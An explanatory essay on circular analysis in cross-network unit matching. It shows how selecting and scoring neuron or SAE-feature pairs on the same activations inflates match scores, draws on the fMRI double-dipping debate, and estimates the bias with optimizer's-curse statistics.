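# Circular analysis in matching units across neural networks: selecting and scoring pairs on the same activations

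## How units are paired across networks and where data are used twice

Circular analysis, when comparing neural networks, means using the same recordings both to decide which parts of two networks correspond and to measure how closely they correspond. The measured similarity is then too high on average, because the researcher picked each pair for its high similarity in those recordings. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues describe the same mistake in brain imaging, which they call double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*.

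A neural network passes each input through layers of simple elements, each of which outputs a number called its activation. A unit here is any element whose activation a researcher records on each input. It may be a neuron, a channel of an image network (one filter applied at every position of the picture) or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Many researchers prefer SAE features to neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

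Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they are trained from different random seeds, but they may still learn the same units. The essay *Zoom In* uses the name universality for the claim that analogous features, and the circuits that connect them, form across models and tasks. Whether this is true affects research strategy, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. If universality largely holds, a detailed analysis of one model will carry over to others, but if every model differs, it makes less sense to spend much manual work on the low-level details of any one of them. *Convergent Learning*, by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), posed the question in a form that later studies still use, and its method for matching units is the basic one.

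### From activations to a table of correlations

The researcher first runs the same images or text through both networks and records every unit's activation on every input. In a language model, each input is a token, which is a word or word fragment. The recordings line up only if both models split the text into the same tokens, so *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models that share a tokenizer, the software that splits the text. In an image network, each position in each picture counts as a separate input. The first layer of Li and colleagues' networks has 55 by 55 positions, so a single image yields 3,025 activations per channel.

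The usual measure of similarity between two such recordings is the Pearson correlation. For unit *i* of network A, with activations *x*, and unit *j* of network B, with activations *y*, over *N* shared inputs, it is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{x_{it}-\bar{x}_i}{s_i}\cdot\frac{y_{jt}-\bar{y}_j}{s_j}$$

where the bars denote each unit's mean activation and *s* its standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 when the two units rise and fall together in exact proportion, and it sits near 0 when neither gives any linear indication of the other. Scale drops out of the formula, so a unit whose activations run ten times larger than its counterpart's can still score 1. If one first subtracts each unit's mean and scales its recording to unit length, the correlation becomes a simple dot product, as Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, note. A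 single matrix multiplication then fills the whole table, with one row for each unit of A and one column for each unit of B.

Correlation misses nonlinear relationships. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their matching with mutual information, which also captures these, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. SAE features are zero on most inputs, so matching them also requires deciding which zeros to include. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps the positions where either feature is zero, on the grounds that a feature firing in one model but not the other is a real disagreement.

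The tables vary widely in size. Li and colleagues compared units only within the same layer, so a first-layer unit had 96 candidates. Gurnee and colleagues searched whole networks. Each of the 98,304 neurons in their medium-sized GPT-2 model had 98,304 candidates in every other model, which makes about 9.7 billion correlations per pair of models, each computed over 100 million tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features of a transformer, the standard design for language models, with those of Mamba, an alternative design, using 1 million tokens. With 24,576 features in each of 24 Mamba layers, every transformer feature had 589,824 candidates.

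### Choosing partners from the table

The simplest rule pairs each unit in A with the unit in B that has the largest value in its row, and uses that value as the match score. Because the rule treats each row independently, several units in A may share one partner in B while other units in B get none. The result also depends on direction, since matching A's units to B can produce different pairs than matching B's units to A.

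The row maximum favours large networks, because a wide layer can contain matches for the units of many different networks. Khosla and Williams show this with two small networks of three units each, whose units have nothing in common, and a third network of six units that contains copies of all the units in the first two. The average row maximum is 0 between the two small networks and 1 between either of them and the large one.

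One-to-one matching removes the sharing by finding the pairing that uses no unit twice and has the highest total correlation. Two layers of 96 units have about 10^150 possible pairings, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one without trying them all. Its total cannot exceed the sum of the row maxima, because each pair's correlation is at most the maximum of its row. *SharedSAE* uses this fact to treat unconstrained best matches between separately trained SAEs as an upper bound on any one-to-one assignment.

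Some studies match units one-to-one with a shortcut that does not always maximise the total correlation. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) pairs the two units with the highest correlation in the table, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining units. Suppose A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The shortcut pairs A1 with B1 and then A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The optimal matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

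How much the matching rule matters depends on the units. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, paired features of SAEs trained from different seeds, first by row maximum and then one-to-one, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by almost 98%. They measured similarity by the angle between the features' directions in the trained weights, without using activations. Weights are fixed once training ends, so this comparison has no error from a limited sample of inputs, whereas every similarity computed from activations is an estimate based on such a sample.

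### Li and colleagues' four networks

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers were slightly modified versions of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. All four performed almost identically, and their first guess was correct for 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images. The researchers then ran the full ImageNet validation set through the networks, correlated the units layer by layer, and paired the units of the first network with those of the second by both rules.

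They sorted the first-layer units by their row maxima and plotted the scores, which fell from near 1 at the top to about 0.3 at the bottom. For most units, especially those with high scores, both rules chose the same partner. Where the rules differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. In the second layer, for example, they found four units in one network and three in the other that all respond to green objects, so a one-to-one rule has to pair one of the four with some other unit.

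Deeper layers matched less well. The authors give the share of units without any match above 0.5, from which the match rate follows.

| Layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | Match rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 63% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 25% |

From the spread of scores they concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only now and then.

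Li and colleagues searched the table of correlations behind these figures for each unit's partner, then used the selected correlation as the pair's score. The networks had not trained on the validation images, but that does not prevent circularity, because the search for partners is a separate fitting step and it used every image that later supplied a score. The resulting bias is upward, so it does not explain why so many deeper units lacked a close counterpart, but it does affect the scores of the units that appeared to have one.

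### What goes wrong when one table does both jobs

Take one unit of network A and three candidates in network B. Each candidate has a true similarity to the unit, meaning the correlation the pair would show over unlimited inputs of the same kind. The researcher has only a finite sample, which adds an error to each value:

| Candidate | True similarity | Sampling error | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
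| B1 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| B2 | 0.45 | +0.07 | 0.52 |
| B3 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.17 |

The row maximum is B2, with a measured similarity of 0.52, but the pair's true similarity is 0.45 and B1 was the better partner. The three errors cancel, so the row's average is correct, but the reported value is 0.07 too high. The error is systematically upward because a candidate with a positive error is more likely to be selected. Over many units, the selected candidates' errors therefore average above zero, and adding more units does not remove this excess. Its size depends on the number of inputs and candidates, and can range from negligible to large.

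Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is biased upward because it is a maximum over many values. They computed a baseline with a random SAE to show how high the maximum would be by chance.

One-to-one matching is also biased when pairs are selected and scored on the same data. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compares features of separately trained models on 13,383 time steps from episodes of the television series *Friends*. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the largest sum of absolute correlations, and the reported result is that same sum divided by the number of features. The significance test shifts one model's recordings in time and repeats the matching at every shift, so the chance values benefit from the search just as the real one does. This makes the test fairer but does not remove the bias from the reported average.

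### Selecting partners and selecting units

Choosing a partner for a unit means choosing a column in that unit's row of the table. Most studies also choose which rows to report, and this second selection can inflate results even when the first has not. In the toy example, a researcher who counts every score above 0.5 as a match would count this unit, although the true scores of its three candidates are all below 0.5.

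A threshold is the most common way to select units. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its average best-match score exceeds a chance baseline by more than 0.5, and 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in their medium-sized model qualify. They add that no principled threshold exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar criterion to five small GPT-2 models on 5 million tokens and tried three cut-offs. At the latest training stage examined, 11.33% of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6, so about as many neurons scored between 0.4 and 0.5 as above 0.5. When so many units score just below a cut-off, a modest upward error in their scores can move a noticeable number of them above it.

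Selection is sometimes less obvious. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, correlate neurons of language models over about 10 million tokens and keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. This rule chooses both each neuron's partner and which neurons are kept. Their main result is the number of pairs kept, which grows with model size but more slowly than the number of neurons. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair counts if neither neuron has a better match, and the count cannot be converted into a match rate at 0.5 or any other threshold.

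After pairing units, Lan and colleagues drop pairs whose strongest activations fall on punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and keep only pairs that share at least one keyword among their five top tokens. The first filter raised their similarity scores considerably. Li and colleagues illustrated their matches with the eight best and eight worst pairs of each layer, and a reader who remembers only the best eight is also selecting pairs after matching, though informally.

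Choosing partners and choosing which pairs to report need separate checks. A researcher might choose partners on one half of the data, score them on the other half, and then report the average of only those pairs that scored above 0.5 on the second half. That average is biased upward even though the partners were chosen on separate data, because pairs whose scores were raised by noise in the second half were more likely to pass the cutoff.

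Selecting units does not bias every later measurement. Nandan and colleagues silenced the neurons they had labelled universal and found that the model's predictions changed far more than when they silenced the others. They had selected the neurons by correlation, and a correlation that is high by chance does not by itself make the effect of silencing larger. It would, however, inflate the average correlation of the selected neurons.

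## The same error in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers argued about this error in 2009, and much of their analysis also applies to matching. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 100,000, and records a noisy signal from each that follows the oxygen level of the local blood. Most papers base their conclusions on a small set of voxels, called a region of interest. Researchers often choose that region by searching the recordings for voxels that respond as their hypothesis predicts. If they then measure response strength in the same recordings, they make the same mistake as a matching study that reports the row maximum.

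### When selection is harmless

Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow a researcher to select part of the data and analyse only that part, provided the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the effect does not exist. One can apply this rule by imagining the experiment repeated many times without the effect, with a fresh selection each time. The selection does no harm if the selected voxels show no effect on average, but if they do show one, the procedure is producing it from noise.

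Matching by row maximum fails this test because the largest correlation in a row would be positive even if no unit of network A had a counterpart in network B.

Some analyses pass the test even though they use the same data twice. A researcher might select voxels by their summed response to two stimuli, A and B, and then test whether they respond more to A than to B. Noise that raises the sum favours neither stimulus, as long as the experiment presents both equally often. If it presents A more often, the estimate for B is noisier, so noise in the selected voxels tends to inflate the response to B more than the response to A, which biases the difference towards B. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore want researchers to demonstrate independence, since criteria that look independent may not be.

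Researchers matching features have a similar option when both SAEs are trained on the same network. They can pair features by their weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and only then correlate each pair's activations. The choice of pairs then doesn't depend on the sampled tokens, so sampling error cannot bias the correlations in favour of the chosen pairs.

The rule concerns distorted numbers, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish from selective reporting, where an author publishes accurate numbers but leaves others out. A figure showing only a layer's eight best pairs, scored on fresh inputs, would be selective reporting.

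They read all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not rest on its circular analysis and they could not measure how much it distorted the results.

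### Demonstrations on data with a known answer

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the size of the problem by running standard analyses on data that did not contain the effect. In their first example, volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, reveals the object's category and which judgment the person was making.

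The researchers selected voxels using all the scanning runs, keeping any voxel that differed between two conditions at p < 0.001, before they split the data into odd runs for training and even runs for testing. For each pair of conditions, they compared a test pattern with the two training patterns and assigned it to the one it correlated with more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They repeated the whole procedure with random numbers in place of the recordings, then redid both analyses with voxels selected on data independent of the test runs.

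| Data | What they decoded | Voxels selected on all runs | Voxels selected independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | Object category | above 90% | about 75% |
| Brain recordings | Judgment task | above 90% | chance |
| Random numbers | Both | equally high | chance |

The circular analysis gave similar results for a real effect, no effect and pure noise. Splitting the data into odd and even runs afterwards did not help, because both halves had already been used to select the voxels. In random data, a voxel passes a test on all the runs mainly when its noise happens to go in the same direction in the odd and even runs, so the selected voxels agree across the two halves because of how they were chosen. Researchers matching units across networks would repeat this mistake if they chose partners using all their tokens, then split the tokens in two and cited the agreement between the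 two halves' scores as evidence for the matches.

The second example is milder and closer to a case where real matches exist. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain volume of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels with a block of 100 active voxels at its centre. The block responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, properly correcting for the number of voxels searched, and found the right place. But at the edges, noise pushed some voxels into the region and others out, and the voxels it added tended to have high noise in condition A. They then tested whether the region responded more to A than to B, where the true difference was zero. The result was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations and at p < 0.01 in 9, whereas a valid test would give about 5 and about 1.

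A strict selection threshold therefore does not prevent bias in the measurement that follows. In matching, too, a pair can pass a strict test against chance and be a real match, but still have an inflated score.

A simulation in their supplement comes closest to best-match pairing. They gave 500 channels random responses to seven conditions, correlated each channel with seven smooth curves that each peaked at a different condition, and assigned the channel to the curve it fitted best. The average response of the channels assigned to each curve then showed strong and highly significant tuning to the condition where that curve peaked, although the data were pure noise. If the seven curves are replaced with the units of a second network, the assignment step is the row-maximum rule.

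### Their policy

Kriegeskorte and colleagues turn the rule into a sequence of choices. A researcher should first ask whether selection is necessary, since a whole-brain map treats every voxel alike and can correct for the number of tests. A matching study can seldom avoid selection. It could summarise the entire table of correlations without choosing partners, but the summary would not show which units correspond.

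If selection is necessary and the researcher can demonstrate that the result is independent of it, the researcher should use all the data for both selection and measurement, because this gives the most precise answer. Otherwise, the researcher should select on one part of the data and measure on another. In fMRI, the recommended split is by scanning run, with odd runs in one set and even runs in the other. Neighbouring moments within a run share noise, so alternating single images between the sets would put the same noise in both. Neighbouring tokens in text are also related, so alternating single tokens would cause the same problem.

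Cross-validation repeats the split, using each part of the data once for measurement and the rest for selection. The researcher has to select voxels again in each fold, using only that fold's training data, so the selected voxels will differ from fold to fold. Selecting voxels once on all the data and cross-validating only the later steps repeats the error from the first demonstration.

They also suggest running the complete analysis, including selection, on random data. If an effect appears, the analysis is circular, but finding no effect does not prove that it isn't. As a last resort, when a result is not central and a proper analysis would be impractical, an author may publish the biased numbers and mark them as biased in the figure itself. Correcting the bias by calculation is possible in principle, but they knew of no one in brain imaging who had done it.

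Splitting the data leaves less for each step and so might miss real effects. One reply is that the selection data give the researcher a specific hypothesis to test. Without them, the researcher would have to test a vaguer one, which usually needs more data.

### The dispute over very high correlations

The best-known dispute about circular analysis concerned a calculation very similar to unit matching. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that correlated brain activity with personality or emotion across people. One study of 13 volunteers reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain area. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response to angry speech.

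Vul and colleagues argued that such numbers were too high to be plausible. Noise in either measure weakens an observed correlation according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

where the reliability of a measure is its correlation with itself when one repeats the measurement. They put the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and that of fMRI signals at about 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship should then produce an average correlation of only about 0.74.

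"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) surveyed 55 articles with 274 significant correlations. Researchers explained how they had calculated the correlations in 53 of the articles, and 28 of the articles had used a circular method. In those 28, the researchers correlated each voxel's activity with a personality score across people, kept the voxels above a threshold, and reported the correlation of those voxels or of the single best one. In matching terms, the personality score corresponds to a unit of network A, the voxels to the candidate units in network B, and the peak voxel's correlation to the row maximum.

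Vul and colleagues showed that this method can produce high correlations from pure noise. They simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and a random personality score. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with the score at p < 0.01, which with 10 people requires a correlation above roughly 0.7. The average activity of those voxels correlated very highly with the score, and the scatter plots looked convincing. Vul and colleagues also searched 3,315 financial instruments over 10 trading days for ones that correlated with the temperature on an Alaskan island, and the best of them had an average correlation of −0.87.

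Circular selection can also create a difference between groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain area correlated with self-reported jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another area showed the reverse pattern. The researchers had chosen the first area for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so the selection inflated only one of the two correlations in each area. The same problem can arise in matching studies when researchers choose partners on one kind of text, such as prose, and then compare the scores with those on another, such as computer code, because part of any drop would come from the selection.

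The paper, first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", provoked several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that the criticised studies had used a valid single-step method. In their account, the studies searched the whole brain for reliable correlations, and the correlations and scatter plots printed afterwards only described what the search had found. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and objected that the demand for corrections cast suspicion on sound methods of inference.

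Neither reply denied the inflation. In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noted that all the commentators who addressed the inflation accepted it, and that the disagreement was about its size and what the published numbers were for. They answered the defence that the correlations were merely descriptive by citing a paper that used a circular correlation to claim that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. That comparison makes sense only if the 74% estimates the strength of the relationship.

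There was little evidence about the size of the inflation. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that the simulation used 10 people while the surveyed studies averaged 18, and that noise is much less likely to produce a correlation of 0.8 with 18 people. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people. They knew of only one reanalysis of real data, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a circular correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 under cross-validation, reducing the explained variation from 66% to 31%. This one case cannot show how large the inflation is in other studies, because it depends on the number of people, the number of voxels, the threshold, the noise and the true strength of the effect.

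About a year later, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols, Poldrack and Vul, who included people from both sides of the debate, answered a common list of questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They disagreed about whether researchers should publish circular estimates. Kriegeskorte and Vul were against it, while Nichols would allow it if the estimates are clearly labelled and a valid test has established that the effect exists. Nichols also observed that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise.

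Lieberman and colleagues' defence is of little use to a study of match rates, because it supports the claim that a correlation exists somewhere, while a match rate at 0.5 is a claim about how large the correlations are.

### Separating reuse from ordinary noise

A circular result can differ from the truth both because the analysis used the same data twice and because noisy data lead to poor choices even when used only once. Castellani, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping*, found a way to separate these two problems while studying why a popular type of model does badly on brain scans.

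The model receives a table of correlations between brain regions, called a connectome, and predicts something about the person, such as a diagnosis. To reduce noise, it first averages each region's values with those of its neighbours, the regions whose measured correlation with it exceeds a threshold. The list of neighbours is called the graph. Usually, the same noisy table supplies both the values and the graph.

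Castellani and colleagues compare this same-sample graph with two others. One is an ideal graph built from the person's true connectome. The other is an independent graph, built from a second recording of the same person that is exactly as noisy as the first. Moving from the ideal graph to the independent one shows what it costs to choose neighbours from noisy data. Moving from the independent graph to the same-sample graph shows the effect of reuse alone, because the two contain equally many wrong neighbours on average and differ only in whether their errors are linked to the errors in the values. They define the contribution of double dipping as

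$$D = \text{MSE}_{\text{same}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{independent}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the prediction.

They proved that, under certain conditions, *D* becomes small when noise rarely changes the graph, and in simulations the two graphs performed almost identically. They then tried to diagnose autism from real scans of 106 brain regions, using the full recording as a stand-in for the truth and a separate part of it for the independent graph. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three recording lengths.

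| Time points | Cost of a noisy graph | Effect of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| 25 | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| 40 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

None of the effects of reuse was significant at the 5% level, and their sign varied. This does not show that reuse is harmless in matching. Castellani and colleagues measured accuracy on people the model had not trained on, so reuse affected the model's input without biasing the scoring, and it could raise or lower accuracy. In best-match pairing, the number used to select a pair is also the reported score, so selection biases the score upward.

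Their design does apply to matching units across networks. A researcher can choose pairs on a second, independent sample of equally many tokens, then score them on the first sample. These pairs are as good on average as pairs chosen on the first sample, because both choices use the same amount of data. If the pairs chosen on the first sample score higher on that sample, the difference is selection inflation.

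The earlier example with three candidates shows why the separation matters. Choosing B2 over B1 lowered the true similarity of the match by 0.03, and reusing the data then inflated B2's score by 0.07. Comparing the reported score with the true similarity of the best available partner would show an excess of only 0.04.

### Where voxels and units differ

The selection step is much the same in both fields. A search through 98,304 neurons of a GPT-2 model is about as large as a search through the voxels of a brain, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that distortions grow with the number of channels searched. Matching is more prone to distortion in one respect, because a best match can be any unit in the network. Brain researchers usually require the voxels of a region to touch each other, and often blur the image first, which limits how closely a selection can fit the noise. One-to-one matching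 adds a constraint, but a weak one when there are thousands of units to choose from.

The noise, however, has a different origin in brain imaging. When a volunteer sees the same picture twice, the scanner records two different responses, because the brain, the blood flow and the instrument all vary. A trained network produces identical activations, apart from rounding, each time it processes the same text, so a correlation between two units over a fixed set of tokens is exact for those tokens. Someone who wanted to know only which units agree best on that text could use the row maximum without bias.

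A claim that two networks learned the same feature is about text in general, so variation between samples of tokens has the same role as measurement noise in a scanner. Brain researchers can avoid the error by showing the same pictures again in a second run, which gives fresh noise. Running the same text through a network again only reproduces the same activations, so the pairs have to be scored on text that wasn't used to select them.

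Which data count as independent also depends on what one wants to generalise to. In their joint discussion, Kriegeskorte and colleagues concluded that separate runs from the same people are enough for claims about those people, but claims about the population require different people. In unit matching, a trained network corresponds to a person. New tokens can test a match between two particular networks, but they cannot show that networks trained from other seeds would match equally well.

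Large matching studies use far more data than the brain imaging studies did. When the true correlation is zero, the measured one is typically off by about 1/√*N* for *N* independent observations, which is roughly 0.3 for 10 people and 0.001 for a million tokens. The real error for tokens is larger than 0.001 because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Still, the large inflation in the personality studies came from samples of a dozen people, so it can't be used to estimate the inflation in a large matching study. Rare features are the likely exception. An SAE feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about ten times in a million, so its correlations depend on about as many informative observations as those brain studies had volunteers.

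Networks' main advantage over brain imaging in this comparison is that a second sample is easier to obtain. Nichols, in the joint discussion, objected to running every experiment twice because "life is too short and research budgets too limited". Scanning is slow and expensive, and a laboratory may have no second set of volunteers. A researcher with two trained language models can usually get a second sample by running more text through them, which takes computing time but no new training or subjects. Matching studies that depend on fixed recordings, such as the *Friends* episodes in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, cannot add data as easily, but they can still split the recordings they have.

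## How much selection inflates match scores and match rates

The size of the bias depends on the number of candidates for each unit, the number of independent inputs used to compute each correlation, and how much the candidates' true similarities differ. Researchers seldom know how much the true similarities differ, but they know the number of candidates and can estimate the number of independent inputs, which is enough to set an upper bound on the inflation.

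### Why the highest score in a row is too high

Let candidate *j* in network B have true similarity ρ*ⱼ* to some unit of network A. The measured correlation is

$$r_j = \rho_j + e_j$$

where the sampling error *eⱼ* averages zero over repeated samples of inputs. (Pearson's correlation does lean slightly towards zero, but only by about 0.001 for a true similarity of 0.6 and 150 inputs.) With *n* independent inputs and roughly normal activations, the typical size of the error, known as the standard error, is (1 − ρ²)/√*n*. At *n* = 100 it is 0.1 for an unrelated pair, 0.064 for a pair at 0.6 and 0.019 for a pair at 0.9, so close matches are also the most precisely measured.

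Decision analysts know the bias as the optimizer's curse, because someone who always picks the option with the best estimate will be disappointed on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Call the candidate with the highest measured score *w*, for winner, and the candidate with the highest true similarity *b*, for best. Then

$$r_w - \rho_w \;\ge\; r_w - \rho_b \;\ge\; r_b - \rho_b$$

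The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true similarity than *b*, and the second because no candidate has a higher measured score than *w*. The last term is the error of one fixed candidate and averages zero, so the first term, the winner's inflation, averages at least zero. In the earlier three-candidate example, the terms are 0.07, 0.04 and −0.04.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the bias disappears, meaning the middle term averages exactly zero, only if the truly best candidate scores highest in every possible sample. Any chance of a wrong choice makes the average positive.

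The proof also covers one-to-one matching, if one treats each complete pairing as a candidate and its total correlation as the score.

The inflation cannot exceed the average size of the largest error in the row, because the winner's error is never larger than that error. The inflation reaches this limit when all the candidates are equally similar to the unit, because then the candidate with the largest error always wins. A unit with no counterpart in the other network is therefore the worst case, and also the easiest to calculate.

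### The best score among unrelated candidates

Suppose that none of *M* candidates has any relation to the unit. Each correlation is then pure error, with a standard error of 1/√*n*. The chance that a normal error exceeds *z* standard errors falls roughly as exp(−*z*²/2), so about one candidate in *M* gets past *z* when *M* exp(−*z*²/2) = 1. Solving for *z* gives the usual approximation for the best score:

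$$E[\max_j r_j] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

It slightly overshoots, because the true chance is smaller than exp(−*z*²/2). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematical paper that needs the same quantity for a different purpose, gives the next term. For *M* independent standard normal values, the average maximum is about

$$\sqrt{2\ln M} - \frac{\ln\ln M + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\ln M}}$$

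where γ is 0.577. With 10,000 candidates, the first term alone is 4.29, the two together give 3.87, and the exact value is 3.85.

Fisher's transformation can convert 3.85 into a correlation. For *n* independent pairs of unrelated values, √(*n* − 3) · arctanh(*r*) is approximately standard normal, as *Assessing time series correlation significance* explains. The transformation accounts for the fact that a correlation cannot exceed 1, which matters when *n* is small. The results for 10,000 unrelated candidates are as follows.

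| Effective sample size *n* | √(2 ln *M* / *n*) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The number of inputs matters much more than the number of candidates. Raising *M* from 10,000 to a million increases the average maximum from 3.85 to 4.86 standard errors, or 26%, and 60% more data would cancel the increase. Cutting *n* by a factor of 100 makes the best score expected by chance ten times as large. *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (Hero and Rajaratnam, 2015) gives an example from searching for high correlations among many variables. With 10,000 variables and 100 samples, doubling the samples allows a million times as many variables without raising the false positive rate.

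Adding more units of network A does not reduce the bias. Castellani and colleagues derive a similar result for brain scans, where only longer recordings, not more participants, reduce measurement error.

Ranking candidates by absolute correlation, so that a strong negative value also counts as a match, in effect doubles the number of candidates. For 10,000 candidates, this raises the average maximum from 3.85 to about 4.02, consistent with the limiting distribution of the largest absolute correlation given in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015).

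Selection inflates the score more when a unit is matched to a combination of units than when it is matched to a single unit. Li and colleagues, for example, also predicted each unit from a few units of the other network. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows with simulated variables that even when one variable is independent of all the others, its correlation with the best combination of any four of them can be very high. Under the formula of Fan and colleagues, the squared correlation with the best *k* of many independent candidates is about the sum of the *k* largest squared errors. With 10,000 unrelated candidates and *n* = 1,000, the correlation is about 0.13 in absolute value for the best single candidate and about 0.24 for the best four together.

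These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. In a real network, many units resemble each other, and the errors of correlated candidates tend to be correlated too. A layer with many near-copies therefore has fewer effective candidates than units, which can only reduce the inflation. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* states that √(2 ln *M*) standard errors remains an upper limit on the inflation for normal errors with any pattern of dependence, and that for large *M*, independent errors produce the most inflation.

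One-to-one matching does little to reduce the inflation when the candidates are unrelated. Suppose the units of A choose in turn, each taking the best candidate still free. The first chooses among 10,000, the next among 9,999, and so on. The average score is about 3.6 standard errors, against 3.85 when units may share partners. The optimal one-to-one matching averages somewhere between the two, because it does at least as well as choosing in turn and no better than matching with shared partners.

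### Near ties

Most interesting units do have some relation to their candidates, and then the inflation depends on how close the competition is. Consider two candidates with the same true similarity and independent errors of standard error *s*. The higher of their scores equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Errors cancel in the average, but the gap is never negative, and half of it comes to 0.56*s* on average. If one candidate is truly ahead by *d*, the winner's inflation falls to

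$$0.56\,s\,e^{-d^2/4s^2}$$

The decline is slow at first and then very fast. The table compares the case of two candidates with the case of three equally spaced ones. All values are in standard errors.

| Gap between neighbouring true similarities | Inflation, two candidates | Inflation, three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

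The figures for three candidates come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”*. Because of a simulation error, their original 2006 article gave the inflation at a gap of one standard error as 0.22 instead of 0.54. The old numbers, which still circulate, make the inflation appear to shrink much faster as the gap grows than it does.

When there are thousands of unrelated candidates, a unit's counterpart is selected only if it scores higher than all of them. At *n* = 150, the best of 10,000 unrelated candidates scores about 0.31 by chance. A counterpart with a true similarity of 0.6 is about five of its own standard errors above that, so it is selected practically every time and its score is almost unbiased. A counterpart with a true similarity of 0.25 usually scores below the best unrelated unit, and when it is selected, it is because its own error was large and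 positive. At *n* = 100,000, the best unrelated candidate scores only 0.012, so the counterpart at 0.25 is also selected practically every time, with almost no bias.

Selection therefore inflates scores most for units that have no counterpart in the other network, and very little for units that have a clear one. In a plot of match scores sorted from highest to lowest, this bias raises the right-hand end and barely changes the left-hand end, so the two networks look more uniformly alike than they are.

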